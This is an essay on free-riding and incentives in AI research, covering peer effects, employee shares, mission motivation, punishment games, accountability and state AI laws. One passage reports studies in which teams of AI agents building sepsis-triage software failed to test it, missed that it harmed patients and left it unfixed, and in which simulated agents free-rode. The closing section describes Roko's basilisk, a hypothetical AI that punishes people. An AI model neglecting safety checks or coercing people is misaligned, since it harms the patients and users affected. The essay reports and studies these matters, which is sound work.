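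Effort is easier to measure among supermarket cashiers, because scanners record how fast each one works. Cashiers on a shift share the same stream of customers, so one who slows down leaves more of them to colleagues. *Peers at Work* (Mas and Moretti, 2009) found that a cashier worked about 1.5 percent faster when the usual speed of their co-workers was 10 percent higher. If crowding out were the main force, the cashier would have slowed down when working with faster colleagues.

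Mas and Moretti used the layout of the checkout lanes to look for the cause. Cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, but not when they could see the fast colleague without being seen. The researchers concluded that the cause was social pressure, since a wish to imitate fast workers would have produced the opposite pattern. The effect was also stronger between people who often shared shifts.

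Both studies deal with work that is easy to see, unlike much of AI research. Pressure from colleagues is therefore likely to affect visible AI work most, such as fixing a bug that is holding up others. It may have less effect on a slow search for a new idea, and it could even push researchers toward work that only makes them look busy.

### Open-source software

Open-source software is a closer match to AI research. Developers publish the code for anyone to use and change, so it is nearly a pure public good, yet many people write it in their spare time.

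In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) attributed much of the effort that goes into open-source software to private rewards. A programmer may need a feature for their own work, enjoy the recognition of other programmers, or want to show their skill to future employers. Projects record who wrote each piece of code, so the author gets credit for it even though everyone can use it. In Olson's terms, these are separate rewards, which free riders do not get.

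Later surveys found a larger role for enjoyment. Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed 684 developers on 287 projects and found that the strongest driver of effort was how creative people felt while working on the project. The developers also wanted to improve their skills and needed the software themselves. About 40 percent were paid, so even open-source development, which is known for being voluntary, is partly ordinary employment. In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, Gerosa and colleagues (2021) surveyed 242 contributors and found that reputation and social motives were more common than in earlier research, while learning and intellectual stimulation still mattered. Experienced contributors often became more altruistic over time.

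These surveys covered only contributors, so they don't measure how many people use the software without contributing. People may also find it more flattering to mention creativity than career plans. But if enjoyment is the main motive, it will draw people to interesting work whether or not society needs it. Designing a clever new training method, for example, is more enjoyable than checking the thousandth test result.

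### Teams of AI agents

AI companies increasingly assign work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents can work in teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams could do the job better while behaving less ethically.

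*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. On one task, agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but made it impossible to do both, to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. Sometimes a single agent built the software, and sometimes a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model.

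With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of the same model would behave on another.

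Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across all models, teams fell short by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it.

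This is good evidence but not proof of the cause, because teams that ran tests may have differed in other ways. The researchers also relied on another AI model to classify the agents' actions from their records. On the news task, the same three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

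The most reliable remedy was a written statement of the system's safety requirements together with a safety lead, a coder whose job was to make the whole system safe and who had permission to change any file. Appointing a safety lead without the document often helped too. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close it on the sepsis task either, apparently because each of the eight could too easily leave the work to the others.

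No one on the team runs the safety check, though everyone would benefit from a working one. This resembles free-riding, but the coders had no free time to protect and no pay to lose, and nothing in the task rewarded them for leaving the check to others. The researchers point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that changes whatever it likes can also cause harm. Unlike free riders, who know what the group needs and prefer to leave it to others, these agents often did not know that the system was failing, or did not regard the failure as theirs to fix. A bonus would not address that, but clearly assigning authority worked fairly well.

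AI agents can free-ride in the ordinary sense if someone gives them a selfish goal. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) had simulated participants play a version of Fehr and Gächter's token game. When the instructions told them to maximize their own final earnings, they gave almost nothing, even though the game allowed them to punish one another. They behaved like the players in the textbook model, unlike most people.

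### How large is the shortfall?

In the team model, a selfish member of a team of six makes one-sixth of the efficient effort, or 17 percent. Students who thought they were shouting in a group of six made 74 percent of their solo effort. In pairs, the model predicts 50 percent, and the students made 82 percent. The altruism formula matches those figures only if each student valued a dollar for someone else at between 64 and 69 cents. That seems implausible, because the noise benefited nobody. More likely, they shouted because a researcher had asked them to. The model leaves out this motive, which employers also rely on.

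Latané and colleagues also fitted a curve to the shouting data, in which each person's effort is proportional to the group's size raised to the power −0.14. If we extend the curve to a team of 100, each person makes about 52 percent of their solo effort, compared with 1 percent in the selfish model. This is weak evidence about engineers, because the data come from 36 students shouting in groups of at most six. But even if the curve is far off, adding people to a team probably reduces each person's effort much less than the model suggests.

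The prediction of near-zero effort is most accurate in long token games among people who cannot talk to or punish one another. Over the 27 rounds, average giving fell by 84 percent from a modest start. The prediction is least accurate where people know each other and can see each other's work. The garment workers and cashiers did not even move in the direction that simple free-riding predicts.

An AI company is more like the garment plant than the anonymous laboratory game, though much of its work is harder to observe. Judging by the rope-pulling and shouting experiments, people might put a tenth to a quarter less effort into work that nobody can trace to one person. Teams whose members have visible, indispensable roles may lose nothing. These figures describe how hard people try at a task they have already agreed to do. None of the studies measured how much unpaid time engineers will give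 to a cause they believe in. Free-riding could be more common in such work, because employers and colleagues exert less pressure.

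## How do AI companies get their staff to work faster?

Much of the work on AI is paid, and AI companies pay a lot for it. In 2025, OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). The average salary was roughly £794,000. Share awards made up £168 million, almost two-thirds of the total. These averages include commercial staff as well as researchers, and a few very large awards could be raising them.

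Shares have made many employees rich at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average. They also held more than 1.1 billion other share awards. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined value at $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, an average of $44 million each. The typical holding was smaller. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 early employees had more than $100 million.

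Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and employees may owe tax on them before they can sell any. AI companies have therefore arranged sales for their staff. By June 2026, OpenAI had held at least eight such sales in five years, paying employees more than $9 billion (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). That August it bought back another $7 billion of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*). Anthropic let its staff sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

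### Does owning shares make people work harder?

Suppose an engineer owns 0.01 percent of a company. If the company's value rises by $1 billion, the engineer gains $100,000. But they receive only one hundredth of a cent of each dollar that their own effort adds to the company's value, so they would gain almost exactly as much if they worked less hard while everyone else kept working.

In the team model, an equal split among 100 people led each to work six extra minutes a week. An engineer who owns 0.01 percent of the company would get one cent from an hour of work worth $100 to the company, enough to motivate 3.6 extra seconds of work a week.

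Anthropic's first day of trading is an extreme example of how little a shareholder's gain can depend on their own work. The shares closed at $97.17, up from the $83 offer price. If current employees held all of the staff's options and awards, the average employee gained about $7.8 million that day, whether or not they worked. That much wealth may even reduce effort, because a person with $44 million needs the next bonus less and can afford to stop working.

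A researcher who takes on a risky idea is probably doing it for some reason other than their shares, such as curiosity, reputation or a manager's request. Shares might matter more to a researcher who could make a breakthrough, but the expected gain can still be small compared with a salary. Suppose an extra month of work on a risky idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding $10 billion to the company's value. The month is worth $10 million to the company on average, but only $1,000 to a researcher who owns 0.01 percent of the company. The average monthly salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary is about £66,000.

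The incentive is stronger for actions that take almost no effort. If the same researcher saves another team $10 million by sending a five-minute message about a failed experiment, their shares gain $1,000 in value. Owning shares may do more to make people pass on what they know than to make them work through the weekend.

### Why companies give shares to everyone

*Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) tested three explanations using data on American firms from around 2000. Options might make employees work harder, attract people who are optimistic about the firm, or discourage staff from leaving. The paper rejected the first and found that the other two fit the data.

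Oyer and Schaefer asked what would have to be true if each firm had chosen its option grants purely to encourage effort. One firm with more than 10,000 employees gave middle managers on $90,000 salaries options worth $272,000, about one millionth of the company. For that grant to be the best incentive, it would have to make a manager produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost the manager about two cents. The firm would also have to pay the manager $22,600 a year to compensate for the risk of holding the options. Oyer and Schaefer argued that if so little effort produced so much extra output, the firm would surely find a cheaper way to reward it. They made an exception for actions that are very valuable, nearly effortless and hard for the firm to observe, which describes the researcher's five-minute message.

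Employees who are optimistic about a firm's share price value its shares at more than the market price, so the firm can hire them more cheaply with shares than with cash. At 205 of the 216 firms in the sample, a fairly risk-tolerant employee who expected the share price to rise by 25 percent a year would have preferred the actual mix of salary and options to a cash salary that cost the firm the same. Anthropic's staff seem to include many such optimists. In early 2026, investors were ready to buy up to $6 billion of their shares at a $350 billion valuation, but many employees kept theirs and the sale fell short of that amount, according to the news site SightsIn Plus. An employee can be confident in the share price without believing in the company's goal, or the reverse.

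Shares also help keep employees from leaving, because they are usually handed over across several years and anyone who quits loses the rest. A cash bonus with the same condition would do this too, but when AI companies are competing hard for researchers, their share prices are likely to be high as well, so the shares an employee has yet to receive become more valuable just as outside offers improve. Oyer and Schaefer calculated that options could be cheaper than repeatedly adjusting salaries if market pay for middle managers moved by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years. Keeping staff helps one company move faster, but it may not speed up AI as a whole, since a researcher who stays at OpenAI is one Google cannot hire.

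There is some evidence that broad share plans improve performance. Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, found that firms did better when their ordinary employees had more to gain from a rise in the share price. Since successful firms might hand out more options, they used a statistical method designed to separate cause from effect. The improvement was small. Annual return on assets rose by 0.17 percentage points when a firm moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the strength of the incentive, according to *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*, a summary by NCEO, an American organization that provides information on employee ownership. The effect appeared only in the half of firms with fewer employees.

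Peer pressure could explain why company size matters. Suppose the staff of a company own 20 percent of it between them, and one employee's slacking costs the company $1,000. In a firm of 50 people, each loses about $4, which might be enough to prompt a colleague to say something, but in a firm of 5,300 each loses less than four cents. Confronting a slacker is unpleasant, so in a large firm everyone can leave it to someone else. Colleagues there may still put pressure on one another for other reasons, as the supermarket cashiers did, but owning shares adds little to that pressure.

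Innovations Report's *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers* describes a conflicting study, co-authored by the accounting professor Nicole Bastian Johnson, that found a measurable effect on company performance from executives' options but no evidence of a similar effect from other employees' options. All three studies concern ordinary companies, where an employee's options were worth far less than they are at Anthropic. Still, at a company with thousands of staff, shares seem much more useful for recruiting and keeping people than for getting them to work longer.

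### Long hours and rival teams

A company can also ask for more hours. In a February 2025 memo, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the sweet spot for productivity. Output in the munitions factories that Pencavel studied peaked at similar hours, but the last few hours of such a week added very little. Fatigue may harm research even more, since a tired researcher can waste a week on an experiment that a rested one would have recognized as pointless.

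A company can have two internal teams compete on the same problem and give a bonus only to the winner. Working harder can then earn a team the whole bonus instead of a small share of the company's gain. A manager can also compare the teams' progress to see which one is slacking. However, the teams may duplicate each other's work and have a reason to hide useful findings. Google instead chose to pool researchers and computing power when it merged its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023.

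### Believing in the mission

AI companies also appeal to their staff's sense of purpose. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, that its purpose is the "responsible development" and upkeep of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by its conduct.

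The economists Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, worked out how a shared purpose changes pay and effort. In their model, a worker chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that a project succeeds. The effort costs the worker *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains π, and the worker gets a bonus *b* plus a personal satisfaction worth θ. The worker therefore chooses

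*e* = *b* + θ.

In this model, satisfaction and money are perfect substitutes, so an employer can offer a smaller bonus to a worker who cares about the goal. If the worker has no attractive alternative and success is worth more to the employer (π) than to the worker (θ), the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2. Suppose π is 0.6. A worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and makes an effort of 0.3. A worker with a θ of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but makes an effort of 0.4.

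The model gives a different result when workers have attractive alternatives, as AI researchers usually do, because the employer has to match what they could get elsewhere. If a worker who cares only about money requires a bonus of 0.5, one who believes in the mission will accept 0.3, and both make an effort of 0.5. Belief in the mission then saves the employer money without producing any more work. The pay at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that competition for staff is strong enough to make this the more realistic case, at least for the researchers whom rivals most want to hire.

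Relying on believers is also risky. If the believer with no good alternative decides that the company has abandoned its goal, their θ falls from 0.2 to zero, and at the old bonus their effort halves, from 0.4 to 0.2. The employer can raise the bonus to 0.3, but then pays more than before and still gets less effort. Besley and Ghatak conclude that organizations full of believers work well but are hard to steer in a new direction. Staff who feel betrayed may also protest or leave.

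One proposed solution is a board of trustees that protects the mission. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of shares with voting rights on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The protection therefore relies partly on what the staff believe, and a great deal of their money now depends on the share price.

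Employees can also disagree about what counts as abandoning the mission. In December 2026, OpenAI reportedly wanted its staff to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of gaining more users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). An engineer who joined to bring AI to as many people as possible might find this discouraging, while one who thinks revenue pays for better research might not. A mission makes people work harder toward the goal as they understand it, which may not mean working faster. A believer in "responsible development", for example, may put their extra effort into safety tests that delay a release.

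### What counts as effort when AI writes the code?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

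Output barely changed when the email went out, so the order itself seems to have made little direct difference. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI tools, and rose further as they used them more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, although productive people may also have chosen to use AI more. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

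Longer hours explain only a small part of the increase. Developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. He et al. estimated that the extra days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. A company that wants more code can now get it more easily by buying computing power than by asking staff to work evenings.

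The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Reviews with written comments became less common, and many reviewers just clicked to approve.

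Careful code review is a shared good that is vulnerable to free-riding. Under a target like this one, the person who writes a pull request gets credit for it, while the reviewer spends time catching mistakes for everyone's benefit. AI worsens this imbalance by letting one person produce more code than several colleagues can read. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

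*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people produced much of the unreviewed code.

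AI tools speed up coding more than they speed up the release of finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved changes rose by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and finished releases by only 30 percent.

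The researchers explain this as a weakest-link problem. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. An engineer who wants to speed up the project should work on whichever of these steps is holding it up, even if that means writing no code. A company that judges engineers by how many pull requests they make would wrongly conclude that this engineer was doing little work.

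The data come mostly from public projects, so they don't show how fast AI companies turn code into new models, but they do raise doubts about whether more output always benefits the public. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps were not worth using, or people had not yet found them.

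## Does the prospect of being held to account make people contribute more?

Besides rewarding contributors with bonuses and shares, a group can penalize people who don't contribute. Economists have tested penalties by adding a second stage to the token game. Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the four-player version. In half of the rounds, players then saw what each of the others had given and could pay to reduce any other player's earnings. Each punishment point took away 10 percent of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30 and left the target with nothing.

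If players cared only about their own tokens, the second stage should have changed nothing. A threat is credible only if the person who makes it would still want to carry it out when the time came. In the last round, punishing someone costs tokens and brings no future benefit, so a selfish player wouldn't do it. Knowing this, nobody would have a reason to behave well in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. In fact, people gave far more of their 20 tokens when they could punish one another:

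| Type of group | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group for ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The prospect of punishment was enough to change behavior. In some sessions, players began with ten rounds without punishment, and contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had lost a token. In sessions that ran in the opposite order, contributions dropped as soon as the threat was removed. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* adds that players kept cooperating even when they could not see the punishments, perhaps because they correctly expected that shirkers would be punished.

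Punishment, however, takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished. In the first round, Fehr and Gächter's players earned about 40 percent less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, but the changing groups took nine rounds to reach that point. A team that works together only briefly may therefore bear the losses from punishment and break up before it benefits.

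Alsobay and colleagues tested a much wider range of games. Punishment raised giving only from 73 or 74 percent of people's tokens to 80 or 82 percent, and on average it left the groups poorer. On a scale from 0 (nobody gives anything) to 1 (everyone gives everything), earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set of games and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop could be chance. The effect ranged from a loss of 44 percent to a gain of 43 percent, depending on the rules. Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of how well punishment would work. Players who can talk can agree on what they expect of one another before they fine anyone.

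### Who pays for the punishing?

Suppose that three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens, but would have earned only 32 by giving everything too. If each of the three contributors spends 1 token to assign one punishment point, the free rider's earnings fall to 30.8 tokens, and free-riding no longer pays. But each contributor would prefer to save the token and let the other two punish. If one of them does so, the free rider keeps 35.2 tokens, and free-riding pays again. Leaving others to bear the cost of punishing or rewarding people for what they contribute is called second-order free-riding.

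In a fixed group, a contributor may have a selfish reason to punish a free rider. One player can assign all three points alone for 4 tokens, and if the free rider then starts giving 20 tokens, each of the others gains 8 tokens a round. If the players will never meet again, the punisher loses the 4 tokens and strangers get the benefit. Yet Fehr and Gächter saw much the same pattern of punishment in extra sessions where no two players met twice. Their 2002 follow-up also ruled out any material gain from punishing, and cooperation again flourished with punishment and broke down without it.

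Their explanation was anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 francs to a project when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. The median student rated their anger at 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Angry people will carry out threats even when doing so costs them money, which makes the threats credible.

Anger is less useful when nobody can see the offense. An engineer can't be angry at a colleague for skipping a safety test without knowing that the colleague skipped it. Companies can instead pay managers to watch for slackers and punish them, as Alchian and Demsetz described.

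### When people punish the wrong person

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated the experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token that a punisher spent took 3 tokens from the target. In every city, some players punished people who had given at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities players punished generous people as harshly as free riders.

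The results varied widely between cities. The average gift was 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it in Melbourne, but 6.4 and 5.7 in Athens. Punishment had no statistically significant effect on giving in five of the 16 cities. The more often players punished generous people, the less their group gave.

Revenge is the most likely motive for punishing generous players. Players could not see who had punished them, but the generous ones were the obvious suspects, and people who had lost tokens to punishment in one round tended to spend more on punishing generous players in the next. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some players may also have resented looking bad by comparison. Antisocial punishment was harsher in places with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging. A correlation across only 16 groups of students isn't enough to show whether weak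 institutions cause such behavior, but it suggests that letting colleagues punish each other works best where people already agree on what is fair.

A little algebra shows why misdirected punishment does so much damage. Let *p* be the chance that a slacker pays a penalty of size *s*, and *q* the chance that someone who works hard pays it anyway. Working hard then reduces a person's expected penalty by (*p* − *q*)*s*. If slacking saves them effort worth *c*, the threat will motivate a selfish person only if

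(*p* − *q*)*s* > *c*.

Suppose an engineer who slacks for a month saves effort worth $5,000, and the penalty for slacking is losing a $20,000 bonus. If managers catch half of the slackers but also mistake 30 percent of hard workers for slackers, working hard reduces the expected loss by only $4,000, so the engineer still gains by slacking. The company could raise the penalty above $25,000, but then hard workers would lose more than $7,500 each on average, and many would leave. If managers mistook only 10 percent of hard workers for slackers, the original bonus would be enough, because working hard would reduce the expected loss by $8,000.

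### Having to explain yourself

People may also work differently if they expect to have to justify what they did. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on how this expectation affects judgment, including when it reduces or worsens bias. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know they will have to answer to an audience they respect, do not know what that audience thinks, and do not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

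Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested an explanation for this. When people know what their audience thinks and have not yet committed to a position, they find it easiest to agree. When they don't know what their audience thinks, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they think harder. Once they have committed to a position, they look for reasons why they were right.

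For example, an engineer reporting test results to a manager who badly wants to launch on Friday knows what the manager wants to hear. The engineer will probably think more carefully if they learn, before running the tests, that a respected colleague from another team will question them about the results. If the questions come only after the launch, the engineer is more likely to defend the decision than to look for what went wrong.

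Some evidence suggests that professionals also try to please their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from real advertising agencies. Accountability could push them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that audiences also vary in how much dissent they are known to tolerate. An AI company that wants to hear about dangers would do well to choose reviewers known to welcome bad news.

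A company also has to decide whether to judge people by their results or by how they worked. Researchers judged only by results may avoid risky ideas, since even a well-designed experiment can fail, but those judged only by method can follow every procedure and discover nothing. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared these approaches among forecasters. Those judged on both method and results made more accurate predictions than those judged on method alone, and shared knowledge better than those judged on results alone. But forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, while a company rarely learns what researchers would have found if they had spent their time on something else.

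### Certainty, severity and the price of a fine

Research on crime helps explain what makes a threat work. *Deterrence*, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, restates the main conclusion of his 2013 review of the evidence, that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. For most crimes, punishment becomes much harsher once a young person is old enough to be tried in adult court. One study he cites found that young men who reached that age thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car was about 5 percentage points higher, but it found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Another found almost no drop in offending at age 18 in Florida.

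More severe punishment can have some effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring at least 25 years in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with only one, but the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. An experiment with people who owed court fines found that even the threat of a short time in jail strongly motivated them to pay, provided that jail was imminent and very likely. Nagin concludes that there has to be some consequence, but that it doesn't have to be harsh.

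Certainty may matter so much partly because an arrest loses people the respect of their friends and family and harms their prospects, whatever the sentence. If so, certainty should matter even more to a well-paid engineer, for whom a reputation for hiding problems could be worse than a lost bonus. The evidence on the speed of punishment is less clear. A review published by NSI (2024) ranks it below certainty and above severity, but Nagin notes that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because some people would rather get an unpleasant punishment over with.

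A small, certain fine can also backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied a group of day-care centers where parents sometimes arrived late, which forced a teacher to stay after closing time. More parents came late after the researchers introduced a fine, and lateness did not fall again when they removed it. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) explain this result as a change in what the extra time meant to parents, from an imposition on the teacher to a service they could buy.

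This was one study of parents, and in the token game fines usually increase giving. But a fine can backfire if it is small compared with what people gain by breaking the rule, and if they had been following the rule mainly out of a sense of duty. An engineer who loses $50 for each skipped safety review may come to see the fine as a fee for skipping it.

### Can a company punish slow work?

For a sanction to work, people must know what the group expects of them. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, contributing everything became the standard, and 82.5 percent of players met it in the last round. No standard emerged in the changing groups, where the most common contribution in the last round, 15 tokens, came from only 14 percent of players. Someone must also be able to see what each person did and correctly identify who fell short, or *q* will be nearly as large as *p*. Finally, people must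 believe that someone will impose the penalty.

Slow research fails nearly all of these tests. No one can say how many weeks it should take to discover a new training method, and a manager often cannot tell an idle researcher from an unlucky one. The threat to fire a talented researcher may also lack credibility, because the company would lose their knowledge and a rival might hire them within days.

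Accountability is much better at getting people to do specific, checkable tasks than at getting them to give their best. If an engineer has agreed to run a particular test before Thursday's release, everyone knows the standard, anyone can check the record to see whether the test ran, and only one person is responsible. A manager can hold the engineer to account without guessing how hard they worked.

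### What American state laws punish

New laws in three American states also rely on accountability, but they apply to companies and concern safety instead of speed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

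These laws penalize companies for failing to disclose risks or report incidents. None of them penalizes slow work or engineers who keep regular hours. A company can know a reporting deadline in advance, and a court can check whether the company met it.

Incidents that a company has kept quiet are harder to discover. California's law makes discovery more likely by protecting whistleblowers. This protection also addresses the problem that Herrmann and colleagues found, since a person who reports wrongdoing is an obvious target for revenge. Illinois's audits could also help, because a company would have to hide the incident from a professional who is looking for it.

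The fines may be too small to matter by themselves. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A company might choose to pay that and stay silent. The evidence on deterrence suggests that raising the chance of discovery would deter companies more than raising the fine, particularly if they would lose customers or staff when news of a cover-up got out.

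### Is it fair to blame people for delay?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the opposite moral accusation in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that slowing AI down will cause deaths and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder". No law supports this, but blame can also be a sanction, especially among people who care what their colleagues think.

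Blaming someone for delaying an AI is fair only if the AI was likely to save more lives than it ended, which depends on disputed estimates of the harm from delay. Someone who holds back a medical AI for six months to fix a dangerous flaw may save more patients than die because of the delay. The person's own action must also have made a difference. If a rival would have released an equally good system the same week, blocking one company's system caused few deaths or none.

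Even then, "murder" is usually the wrong word, because it normally implies intent to kill. People who want to slow AI down generally say they are trying to prevent deaths. If they are wrong, the closest ordinary charge is negligence, and that is fair only if they ignored evidence a careful person would have considered. The same standard would have to apply to a developer who releases a system too early and kills people with it.

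The accusation is weaker still against an engineer who does less than they could. Andreessen was writing about people who prevent AI from existing, which an engineer does not do by declining to work on Saturday. If failing to give up free time to save strangers were murder, nearly everyone who could give more to charity would be a murderer. An engineer may have some duty to help, but it is hard to say how much extra work that duty requires, and no one can trace a particular death to a day the engineer took off.

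Blame of this kind could also make AI less safe. When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to conform instead of thinking critically. An engineer whose bosses agree with Andreessen is in that position, and he might keep quiet about a flaw because reporting it would delay the launch. Andreessen did not say who should punish those responsible for delay, but some people have imagined a future AI doing it.

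## Could the threat of punishment by a future AI make people build it?

On July 23, 2010, Roko Mijic described such an AI on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the future of AI. He posted under his first name, and his argument became known as Roko's basilisk. It was named after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because readers supposedly endanger themselves just by learning of the argument.

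Roko was writing about people who give money to reduce existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. All of humanity benefits from these gifts, but the donor pays for them. In a post the day before, Roko had discussed how hard this was on donors, including some whose partners had threatened to leave them over their donations. Punishing people who gave too little would give each donor a personal stake in giving enough.

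In the argument, the AI that punishes people is benevolent. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed building an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI might have saved many of them if it had existed sooner. LessWrong deleted Roko's post, but RationalWiki, a website critical of the forum, quotes the key passage in its article *Roko's basilisk*. Roko wrote that the AI might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than all of their disposable income. He called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

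People who had never heard of existential risk would be safe, while perhaps the least generous half of the donors would suffer terribly. In the token game, this would be like fining a player who gave 15 of their 20 tokens and sparing one who hadn't read the rules and gave nothing. Such a threat gives people a reason to donate more, but also to avoid learning about the problem.

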